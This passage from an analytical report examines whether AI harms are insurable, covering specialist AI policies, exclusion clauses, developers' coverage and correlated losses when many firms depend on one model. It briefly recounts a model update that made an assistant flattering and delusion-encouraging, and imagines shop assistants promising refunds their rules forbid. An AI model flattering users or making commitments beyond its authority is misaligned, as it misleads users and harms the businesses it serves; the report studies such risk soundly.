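or 0.04 percentage points, so a reading above 2% would be more than ten standard deviations from the average. A lender with only 200 applications would see a rate above 2% by chance nearly one year in five. With heavy use, then, Munich Re is mainly insuring against a real change after the test, such as a new kind of applicant that the software handles badly. Engineers call this model drift, and Leung and colleagues describe it as the main risk that aiSure covers. Munich Re also charges more as use grows, limits what it will pay under each guarantee, and receives regular reports that could reveal several systems failing together.

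The test before the sale removes much of the information asymmetry that worries insurers, but it requires a task with checkable answers. It is much harder to agree on an error rate for a chatbot that customers can ask about anything. An average error rate is also a poor guide to the cost of the worst error.

Three younger companies sell broader cover. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, covers damages and legal costs when an AI model makes errors or invents information. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC, the start-up behind the incident index, insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer and links the cover to an audit against its own standard. Testudo began selling in January 2026 to medium and large companies that use generative AI, and its policy covers lawsuits. Neither CSIS nor Leung and colleagues give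 a limit for Testudo or for Munich Re's aiSure, but CSIS puts the highest limits in the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

AIUC's limit would have covered most of the cyber losses that Biener and colleagues studied. If AI losses are distributed similarly, specialist insurers can already cover most of them by number. The large cases far exceed what these insurers cover. Wolf River's claim against Google is more than twice AIUC's limit, and Anthropic's copyright settlement is thirty times that limit.

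The specialists have little experience to show that their prices are right. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the affirmative products, and when they wrote, Armilla and AIUC had been selling theirs for less than two years. The products are evidence that some insurers will risk a limited amount of money on AI, but we don't yet know whether those insurers will make a profit.

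Policies can also cover less than their marketing suggests. Hunton's lawyers, writing for Bloomberg Law, describe policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion could apply to every large language model. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in 2024, but according to CSIS the addition covers only companies that develop or deploy their own models. A firm that uses ChatGPT does not qualify, although it has less control over the model and probably needs cover more.

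### Silent coverage and its removal

Most businesses that have cover for AI losses probably have it by accident, under policies that neither name nor exclude AI. This is called silent coverage. For example, a shop's general liability policy pays if the business injures a customer. If the shop's AI assistant gives dangerous advice about a power tool and a customer is hurt following it, the insurer may have to pay because the policy doesn't exclude AI. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed they already had insurance for generative AI risks.

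Customers can't rely on this cover, because a court may disagree with them about what the policy means. Insurers dislike it because they have promised to pay for losses they never priced. They had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, the insurance market Lloyd's of London required insurers to state whether their property policies covered or excluded cyber losses, as Leung and colleagues recount.

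In the United States many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Three of its optional clauses for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Verisk describes them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026):

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, if they arise out of generative AI.
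- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

The shop's cover depends heavily on which form is in its policy. With CG 40 48, it would still be covered for a claim by the customer with the power tool, but not for one by a rival that the shop's AI assistant falsely called a fraud. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI, systems that take actions on their own.

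Some insurers have written their own, broader clauses. W. R. Berkley's exclusion, for directors and officers, professional liability and fiduciary liability policies, removes claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer could invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely alleged that a company used AI, even if the allegation were false. Hunton's lawyers also warn customers about exclusions for losses "arising out of" AI, because courts may apply those words to losses only incidentally connected to AI.

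These clauses affect a customer only once an insurer adds them to that customer's policy. The insurer first files the wording with state regulators, then usually decides at renewal which customers will get it. Most of the alarming numbers come from the filing stage. CSIS, citing an April 2026 report in The Information, says state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damage. It also says more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Hunton's lawyers cite a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

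The 2,369 filings overstate the number of insurers refusing to cover AI, because one insurer can file several forms in many states. The total comes to about 48 filings per state. An insurer that filed all three Verisk forms in all 49 states would account for 147 filings, so sixteen such insurers could produce nearly the whole total. The real number of insurers is probably larger, since many will have filed fewer forms or in fewer states.

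An insurer may also obtain approval for an exclusion and never use it. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. That autumn, Hunton's lawyers still described the rollout as limited. They thought customers should worry more about older exclusions for cyber incidents, professional services or intellectual property, which insurers can also apply to AI claims.

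This could change quickly, since an insurer with an approved form can add it at the next renewal. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly add some version of an AI exclusion to most kinds of cover. But she also thinks they have reasons to hesitate, because a broad exclusion will make a policy less attractive to customers who use AI throughout their business. Marsh's threat to send clients elsewhere gives insurers another reason to hesitate. Some insurers have instead chosen a sub-limit, which is less visible than an exclusion. The policy still covers AI losses, but only up to a small part of its usual maximum.

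Several of the figures behind the alarm come from companies that sell AI insurance. Insurance Journal and CSIS both report that American AI lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. They took the figure from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, but an editor's note in Carrier Management traces the data to Testudo, which sells AI insurance. CSIS describes the figure as a cumulative total, which can only go up. CSIS also cites an AIUC report, co-written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent coverage that nobody has priced. These companies have studied the problem more closely than most and may well be right, but customers are more likely to buy a new policy if they believe their existing ones won't cover them. General insurers can also benefit from exclusions by removing AI from a policy and then selling the cover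 back for an additional premium.

### Which risks lack cover

In work for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, Jia and colleagues graded generative AI against Berliner's criteria for insurability. It did worst on maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry, which are all actuarial criteria. The market and societal criteria pose lesser difficulties. CSIS's summary of the assessment is unreliable on this point, because one passage lists loss frequency among the three failures and another lists average loss.

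Some of the reasons for the poor grades are likely to last longer than others. Insurers can't estimate an average loss because they have few past claims and because the same kind of error might cost a few dollars in a shop and millions in a hospital. More claims would help, and Jia and colleagues expect enough losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate how often they happen. Insurers also face information asymmetry because they can't easily verify how a customer uses AI, and because customers can modify a system after buying the policy. Audits, tests like Munich Re's and duties to report changes would reduce it.

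The maximum possible loss is a harder problem. Jia and colleagues give the example of faulty or malicious AI-generated code that massively disrupts services. Handling more ordinary claims would not make such an event smaller, and low policy limits would protect only the insurer.

Jia and colleagues also reproduce a table, adapted from the broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of business insurance. The table marks 10 of the 112 combinations as available, 19 as limited, and 83 as excluded unless the customer negotiates an addition. CSIS reports these counts as 13, 9 and 90, which does not match the table. It presents the table as showing that insurers are retreating from AI, since about three-quarters of the combinations lack cover.

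But most of those gaps would exist without AI, because each kind of policy is meant for particular losses. An employment policy isn't meant to pay for patent infringement, for example. A company that bought several kinds of policy could get at least some cover for 11 of the 14 losses. Nine are marked as available under at least one kind of policy, including copyright infringement, defamation, discrimination, privacy breaches and business interruption. Two more, bodily injury and damage to physical property, have only limited cover. The other three have no cover in any column: stolen or lost financial assets, market manipulation and autonomous weapons. According to the table, stolen or lost financial assets need a crime policy, which isn't one of the eight kinds listed, so a company that also bought one could perhaps get cover for 12.

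This supports the sceptics more than CSIS's count suggests, but only up to a point. The table shows which kinds of loss a policy may cover, but not how much an insurer will pay. The coverage it shows also depends on a company being able to afford several policies and a broker to coordinate them. In the same survey, more than 90% of firms wanted insurance for generative AI risks and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms were willing to pay that much. People also tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do.

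Leung and colleagues made a more detailed map by comparing 55 AI threats, ranging from invented answers to self-spreading malicious prompts, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently decided whether the public material showed affirmative cover, silent coverage, an exclusion or no position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, and settled disagreements by discussion.

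Leung and colleagues found no position in 969 combinations. The other 461 were split among affirmative cover (243, or 52.7%), silence (127, or 27.5%) and exclusion (91, or 19.7%). They conclude that insurers are sorting AI risks by type, expanding affirmative cover for some threats and removing others from older policies. Insurers most often cover copyright infringement, invented answers, leaks of sensitive information, and tampering with a model's training data. No product affirmatively covers employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved.

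The percentages depend on how the study counted cover and which products it included. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, even though the contract might cover less, and they call their figure for affirmative cover an upper bound. They included 14 of the 26 products because those products offer affirmative AI cover, and only six of the 26 were exclusions. Adding another ten ordinary liability policies would have made the share of silent coverage much larger without any change in the market. The study also gives a small specialist the same weight as an insurer with millions of customers.

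Comparing the threats with each other is more informative, because Leung and colleagues checked every threat against the same 26 products. They found no product that covers losses that accumulate across many insurers' customers when one widely used model fails. They consider this the only new insurability problem on their list. The other difficult cases, such as companies that lie about their use of AI, either have long been outside liability insurance or require safer software before insurance.

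Insurers do not necessarily offer the most cover for the most common harms. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper cited by Leung and colleagues, matched their threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three affirmatively covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be under-recorded, since journalists rarely hear about software that slowly becomes less accurate. Still, the pattern makes sense if insurers start with what they can measure. Munich Re can test a model for drift before it sells a policy, but testing a company's software can't show whether an employee will believe a fake video call.

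### The developers' own cover

The companies that build frontier models have the greatest need for large coverage limits. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report, based on unnamed people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount.

CSIS concludes that insurers will cover such developers only up to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's policy alone can't establish that limit, because the company may have declined to buy more at the price offered. Better evidence comes from Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who says the industry does not yet have enough capacity for model providers. As a broker, he would gain from arranging a larger policy if he could find insurers to write it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered setting up captives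 like BP's, but these would only set aside the companies' own money.

Developers also limit their exposure through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a firm that spends $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000, even if a fault cost it millions. Developers do promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but for most other losses the customer has to rely on its own insurance. This is one reason silent coverage and its removal matter.

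In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, quoted in part by the National Law Review, Anthropic warned that its insurance might not cover all liabilities from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour, or their use in high-risk settings. It said that individual insurers, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the exposure from a catastrophic AI incident. It also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

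Opponents of the sceptical view can fairly quote this, since it comes from a company with strong commercial reasons to reassure investors. But lawyers write the risk section of a share offering partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so they have little reason to leave anything out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The passages about insurance give no estimate of the catastrophe's probability or cost. They also concern the extreme case, which someone could concede and still believe that most AI harms are insurable.

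The filing's account of ordinary losses may be more troubling for the sceptics. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion settlement, and that the company has given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. The insurance fell short even though the settlement came from a familiar kind of lawsuit with known claimants, and Anthropic is one of the richest AI companies.

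### What exclusions prove

An insurer might exclude AI because it doesn't know what its policy wording covers, because it lacks the data to set a price, or because one event could produce claims from many customers at once. Clearer wording and more data could make AI insurable within a few years, but the risk of simultaneous claims could remain however much insurers learn.

There is good evidence that policy wording is a problem. Hunton's lawyers found no standard definition of AI among the policies. One form refers to systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", and another to systems with varying degrees of autonomy that may adapt once in use. An insurer that can't tell which AI losses a general policy covers may sensibly exclude AI there and cover it in a separate policy with clearer terms. Leung and colleagues note that specialist insurers already cover many of the threats that general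 insurers exclude, so those exclusions reflect where insurers want the risk covered and don't show that it is uninsurable.

There is equally strong evidence that insurers lack data. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI. CSIS also quotes Lockton Re's finding that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks.

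A shortage of data can keep insurance from being sold even when the underlying risk is modest. Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $1 million loss is between 0.5% and 4%. To be safe, it charges for 4%, or $40,000 before expenses. A customer who believes the chance is 1% expects to lose $10,000 a year and refuses to buy. Now suppose other insurers sell 10,000 one-year policies and receive 100 claims. If the losses are independent and the risk stays the same, the likely range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The insurer can then charge $12,000 before expenses, and the customer may well accept.

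Low limits make it less risky for insurers to sell the first policies. The same mistake about the probability of a claim costs a tenth as much at a limit of $100,000 as at $1 million. Jia and colleagues recommend this approach and urge insurers to start with small trials without waiting for perfect data. We would therefore expect low limits in a new market whether insurers are still learning or the risk is permanently too large for them. Armilla's higher limit in 2026 fits the first explanation, but it is only one change by one company.

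Cyber insurance is the sceptics' best precedent. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow terms and very low limits. Through the 2000s and 2010s, the Insurance Services Office published clauses that removed electronic data and cyber losses from general liability policies, and specialists sold separate cover for those losses. Large data breaches at companies such as Target, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers loss data they could use to set prices. According to CSIS, American customers were by then paying several billion dollars a year for standalone cyber insurance. A large part of cyber risk thus proved insurable despite the early exclusions.

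CSIS itself doubts that AI insurance can develop as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and businesses are adopting AI much faster. AI systems may also change so quickly that past claims are a poor guide to future ones, which would undermine the calculation above. CSIS also argues that a fault in a widely used AI model could affect all its users, whereas a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every company with the same software. This overstates the difference, since CSIS's own example of a shared failure, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, involved conventional software. Cyber insurers built a large market despite some risk of simultaneous claims.

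Their success doesn't show that they could pay for the worst case. Insurers can collect billions of dollars in premiums and remain solvent because they limit what they pay for extreme events. Terrorism is a less encouraging precedent. According to CSIS, IRA bombings in London in the early 1990s drove reinsurers out of the British market for terrorism cover on commercial property, and the government had to help set up a pool to keep central London insurable. Whether AI is more like terrorism or ordinary cybercrime for insurers depends on how much damage one event can do across many customers, and the number of exclusions they have filed doesn't measure that.

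The wording of future policies could show more clearly whether insurers are worried about shared failures. Leung and colleagues expect that insurers with this worry will set special limits for losses with a common source, or exclude incidents at a named model provider while still covering a customer's own mistakes. The three Verisk forms make no such distinction. CG 40 47 would exclude both a single defamatory answer from one shop's chatbot and a fault that harmed the customers of ten thousand shops.

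## Failures shared by many users of the same model

Most shops that use an AI assistant have no dealings with the company that developed the underlying model. The developer sells access to software firms, which build products on the model and sell subscriptions to shops. Shops that have never heard of each other may therefore depend on the same model. Each shop buys its own insurance, and the shops' insurers pass some of their risk to a smaller number of reinsurers.

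### From one fault to thousands of claims

In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable. It withdrew the update a week later, after many users found that the model now encouraged delusions, as Trout and colleagues recount. A similar update could lead to insurance claims in the following way:

1. A provider's update makes its model too willing to agree with users.
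2. Shopping assistants built on the model start using the new version, although the software firms have changed nothing in their own products.
3. Customers at thousands of shops ask for refunds that the shops' rules don't allow, and the assistants promise to pay them.
4. The customers hold the shops to these promises, as Air Canada's passenger did, and the shops claim on their insurance.
5. The insurers pay and try to recover the money from the provider. They inherit only the rights their customers had, so a contract that limits the provider's liability to a year's fees also limits what the insurers can recover.

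Everyone would notice an outage at once, and firms would claim for lost income under contingent business interruption cover, which pays when a supplier's failure stops the policyholder's business. A defect can go unnoticed for much longer, because an AI agent may seem to work normally while giving plausible but wrong answers. The claims could then arrive over many months under several kinds of policy, and insurers might be slow to realise that they had a common cause.

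A security flaw can also affect every user of a product. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI agents, that was present in every agent on the system and could have exposed customer records. They note that security researchers found most known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them on a large scale.

Firms that use different models may still share other dependencies. Three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. A court ruling that widened liability for AI errors would also raise the expected claims of thousands of firms on the same day, even if their software had nothing in common.

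### How concentrated the market is

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market, but they are inconsistent about which market they mean. They describe the figure in one place as a share of deployments and in another as a share of the enterprise market for model APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software uses another company's model.

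Their source is the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, whose *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, or 88% together. These are shares of business use through APIs, so they support only the second description. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers may not appear in them. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason to be careful with the ranking, though perhaps less so with the total.

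The three providers' combined 88% share overstates how many firms a single provider's failure could reach. If the figures are right, a fault at the largest provider would reach at most about 40% of this market, and fewer firms if the fault affected only one of its models. Only a weakness common to all three providers could reach the full 88%. An insurer's exposure could be higher or lower than the market's, depending on its customers.

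### What a small correlation does to a large pool

The insurer with 10,000 policies in the first section was safe because its customers' losses were independent. Correlation measures how closely two policies' losses move together, with 0 for losses that are independent and 1 for losses that always coincide. If every pair of policies has the same correlation r, and one policy's loss has a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of the average loss over n policies is

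s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n).

When r is zero, this is the earlier s ÷ √n, or about $1,000 for the 10,000 policies. When r is only 0.01, it becomes

$99,500 × √((1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ÷ 10,000) ≈ $10,000,

which is as large as the expected loss. Adding policies barely helps. With 1,000 policies the figure is about $10,400, and with a million it is about $9,950, because it can never fall below s × √r. CSIS writes that a pool exposed to one model turns out to be a single large insured. That would be true if r were 1. At 0.01, the 10,000 policies spread risk about as well as 99 independent ones, which is bad enough.

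Even a correlation of 0.01 can come from a serious event. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100, each firm has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 million, and that in the remaining year a shared failure raises this chance to 10.9%. The average chance is still 1%, and the correlation between any two firms is 0.01. At the old premium of $13,000, the insurer collects $130 million a year. It usually pays about $90 million in claims and has $40 million left before running costs. In the bad year it receives about 1,090 claims, for $1.09 billion, and the shortfall of $960 million equals the surplus from 24 ordinary years.

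The insurer could easily fail to anticipate this. There is about an 82% chance that twenty years would pass without a bad year, so a long profitable record would be weak evidence that the price was right. Hurricanes also cause correlated losses, but insurers know which houses are near the coast and can relate damage to wind speed. Leung and colleagues point out that model failures have no comparable scale of severity.

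Leung and colleagues also argue that no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss. That depends on how many firms one failure harms. To survive the bad year in the example, the insurer needs nearly $1 billion of capital in advance. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, a premium that covers expected claims and this return comes to about $17,300. Some firms would refuse to pay this, but many might accept. If the shared failure instead comes once in a thousand years and strikes all 10,000 firms, expected claims are almost the same, but the premium rises above $80,000. Leung and colleagues assume that every customer of the failed model faces a claim at once, which is the case where their argument is strongest.

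Spreading policies across providers reduces the danger by less than one might hope. Suppose that losses have a correlation of 0.01 between customers of the same provider and none between customers of different providers. With Menlo's market shares, the chance that two customers share one of the three large providers is

0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.28.

The average correlation is then about 0.0028, and the standard deviation of the average loss is about $5,300. That is roughly half the earlier figure but still five times the figure for independent losses. This improvement depends on different providers' models failing separately.

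### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers.

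*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Without this correction, two highly accurate models would look alike simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

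These studies give less reason to expect a second provider to catch the first one's errors, but their figures can't serve as the r in the insurance formula. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and two very accurate models might have few of those. Mistakes in a leaderboard's answer key could also inflate the agreement among the best models, since they would all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. To cause insurance losses across many firms, a shared error would also have to come up in their work and cost them money. Some shared errors, such as one about medieval history, would harm almost nobody, but an error about a common drug dose could harm patients in many hospitals.

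Other faults differ between providers. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to make models from several companies reproduce copyrighted books. The results varied widely even though the models were of similar age and ability, and the differences seemed to come largely from the safeguards each company had added. Models from different providers may therefore share gaps in knowledge more than weaknesses in safeguards, though a single experiment on copyright is weak evidence for this.

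### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

No failure of a shared AI model has yet caused a major insured loss, so the best precedents come from ordinary software. In June 2017 attackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, malware that made data on infected computers unusable. It travelled from offices in Ukraine into the worldwide networks of companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, according to Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018).

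Property Claim Services, a Verisk unit that estimates the insurance industry's losses, put the insured part at about $3 billion. Most of it was silent coverage, largely under property policies. Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued in court for years that the war exclusion applied. They lost on that question, and the last of them settled in 2024. Insurers survived because $3 billion was small for the property insurance market as a whole, and they could spread the cost over several years.

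In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Trout and colleagues put total American losses in the tens of billions, although one of the two articles they cite reports the Parametrix figure. Both estimates could be right because Parametrix left out small companies, public hospitals and government offices. But for the total to reach even $20 billion, everyone else in the country would have had to lose nearly three times as much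 as the Fortune 500, which is possible but can't be inferred from the Parametrix figure.

Insurers paid only a small part of either amount. Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Companies bore much of the rest because their policies had low limits, large deductibles, and waiting periods, the first hours of an outage that the insurer does not pay for.

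An accumulation model estimates how much one event would cost across all of an insurer's policies. A simple example shows the effect of a waiting period. Suppose that 4,000 of an insurer's 10,000 customers use the same AI provider, that 30% of those 4,000 can switch to a backup, and that the other 2,800 each lose $5,000 for every hour the model is down. An eight-hour outage costs these customers $112 million, but if their policies have an eight-hour waiting period, the insurer pays nothing. A twenty-hour outage costs them $280 million, and the insurer pays the $168 million lost after the eighth hour.

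So the insurers' survival does not mean the harm was small. But the victims and their insurers could together pay for the total damage in both cases, and neither event caused a general collapse of cyber insurance. Leung and colleagues think shared dependence is the main obstacle to insuring AI. They say a serious failure at an AI provider would count against this view if it caused widespread losses but little disruption to insurance. A failure that followed CrowdStrike's pattern would probably meet that test.

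Insurers need much better data before they can confidently apply such a model to AI. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depend on the same providers, cloud companies or data sources. They want modellers to define specific events and estimate the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyberattacks. Losses from an outage are easier to estimate because an insurer can count the hours. For a defect that gives slightly wrong advice, the insurer would have to guess how long it would go unnoticed, how many people would act on the advice, and how many of them would sue.

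### The $50 billion line and the $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion, including failures of a shared supplier like CrowdStrike. They expect almost no private cover above that figure, for catastrophes such as bioterrorism and loss of control. They give no calculation for the $50 billion figure, and they write in their summary that private insurers could bear at most the low tens of billions, which would leave some events below $50 billion too large for insurers to cover.

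The $50 billion limit also depends on which losses count. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars, three times the limit. But the direct loss of life and property came to $56 billion, only just above it, and insurers paid for much of that before they withdrew from terrorism cover. Insurers have also paid for natural disasters of about this size, such as Hurricane Ian in 2022, for which the reinsurer Swiss Re estimated insured losses of $50 billion to $65 billion. The industry as a whole evidently has enough money to pay a $50 billion claim. The limit makes more sense as a judgement about how much insurers would commit to a risk they can't yet model.

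For insurers, the total loss from a shared failure matters much more than the number of claims. The total could reach $50 billion if 10,000 firms lost $5 million each, or if a million firms lost $50,000 each. CSIS quotes Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who worries about an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". But 10,000 losses of $50,000 would total $500 million, about what he thinks insurers could absorb from a single company.

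In the worst case Trout and colleagues consider, an AI disaster does around $100 billion of direct damage. Insurers then withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, regulators react harshly and investors sell, and the American economy loses several trillion dollars of output over five years. The direct damage would be only a few per cent of the total loss.

Their main historical example does not support a ratio that large. The 2001 attacks cost $150 billion, about 2.7 times the direct damage. At the same ratio, $100 billion in direct damage would lead to a total cost of about $270 billion. To reach even $3 trillion, indirect losses would have to be more than ten times as large, relative to direct damage, as they were after 2001. Trout and colleagues can fairly reply that the cost might have been considerably higher if the government hadn't stepped in quickly, but a government would presumably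 step in after an AI disaster too.

Two cited cyberattack scenarios give more support to loss estimates in the trillions. *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe* (Ruffle et al., 2014) describes a scenario in which malicious code in widely used database software silently corrupts companies' data, and estimates that world output would fall $4.5 trillion to $15 trillion short of forecast over five years. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2015) describes a hypothetical attack on the American power grid that costs $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its most severe version.

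The database scenario remains relevant despite its age because it closely resembles a hidden defect in a shared AI model. But it was designed to test how companies would cope with an extreme event, and it is not evidence that such an event is likely. Much also depends on whether firms respond to a failure at one provider by abandoning AI, as Trout and colleagues fear, or by moving to a competitor.

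The economy's dependence on AI investment is a better reason to think the indirect losses could be unusually large. Trout and colleagues report that leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release. A disaster that destroyed investors' confidence could therefore do far more damage through the stock market than through insurance claims. But Trout and colleagues acknowledge that disappointing profits alone could have the same effect. If share prices were already too high, blaming the whole fall on the accident that set it off would be misleading.

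### Making the loss smaller or moving it elsewhere

The danger of a shared failure depends heavily on how differently firms use the same model. One company may let its assistant issue refunds, while another uses it only to draft replies that an employee checks. A fault that is expensive for the first may cost the second nothing. In the earlier example, suppose that the bad year raises each firm's chance of a loss by one percentage point instead of ten. The correlation falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, because it depends on the square of the increase, and the standard deviation of the average loss falls to about $1,400. The shared failure then causes about 100 extra claims instead of 1,000. Human checks and limits on what an agent may do therefore reduce both the damage and the correlation between firms' losses.

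Shared failures are also easier to insure when each user's loss is small. If a faulty model leads 10,000 shops to promise one $200 refund each, the total is only $2 million, and few of the shops will file a claim. But the same fault in software that approves loans could cost each company millions.

Switching providers can prevent much of the damage from an outage. Trout and colleagues believe that most application developers keep backups with a second provider, though they cite no measurement. A backup is of little use against a defect nobody has noticed, because the firm has no reason to switch. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that the second model might sometimes make the same error. If many firms switched at once, they could overload the remaining providers, so Trout and colleagues want common rules for spreading demand during a failure.

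Providers can reduce the harm by withdrawing a faulty version. This is easier for them than it was for CrowdStrike, because restoring the old version on their own servers corrects the model for all their customers, and nobody has to repair thousands of computers. They can't do this for copies that other companies have downloaded. Withdrawal also doesn't reverse decisions the model has already influenced, such as loans granted or medicines prescribed.

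Trout and colleagues add that models are replaced quickly, so a hidden defect has less time to accumulate claims than a toxic chemical that injures people for decades before anyone sues. This is a benefit, but each new version could also introduce a new defect.

Exclusions and limits at first only change who pays, as in Gen Re's example of the shared coding assistant. If the insurer with the $960 million shortfall had capped its payment at $100,000 for each of the 1,000 extra losses, its shortfall would have been $60 million, and the firms would have had to pay the other $900 million. If it had excluded these losses, the firms would have had to pay the full $1 billion.

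Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, even though they want insurers to cover more AI risk in the long run. They admit that an exclusion for provider failures would be hard to apply. When an assistant invents a refund rule, the cause may be the underlying model, the shop's instructions to it, or an outdated document it used. Without detailed records of what the system did, the insurer and the shop may be unable to prove which. With the exclusion in place, they could end up disputing whose software made the mistake instead of whether the policy covers AI.

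Policies must also settle what counts as one event. Suppose a faulty model causes a firm to lose $40,000 on each of 50 customers, or $2 million in all. The firm's policy has a per-event deductible of $50,000 and a per-event limit of $1 million. If the 50 losses are a single event, the insurer pays $1 million. If they are 50 separate events, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. After the 2001 attacks, insurers fought over whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies should specify in advance whether, for example, similar errors caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

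Moving losses onto firms can still reduce those losses in the long run. A firm that knows it isn't insured against its provider's failures has more reason to arrange a backup or keep an employee involved in important decisions. But it has to rely on the provider to inspect or repair the model. The provider would lose customers after a serious failure, but because its contracts cap its liability, it would owe each customer little.

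## Misuse by criminals and states at scale

Criminals and governments can deliberately harm as many firms as a faulty update does by accident, and they can look for the flaw that does the most damage. They also cause a huge number of small losses that have little in common except the method. Because misuse ranges from a stolen deposit to a pandemic, the claim that AI harms are bounded may hold for some kinds of misuse but not others.

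### What cheaper attempts change

An attacker who wants money will pick a target if the chance of success, multiplied by the likely takings, exceeds the cost of trying. If an attempt takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time and succeeds 2% of the time, only victims with more than $100,000 to lose are worth attacking. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $20, anyone with more than $1,000 to lose is worth attacking.

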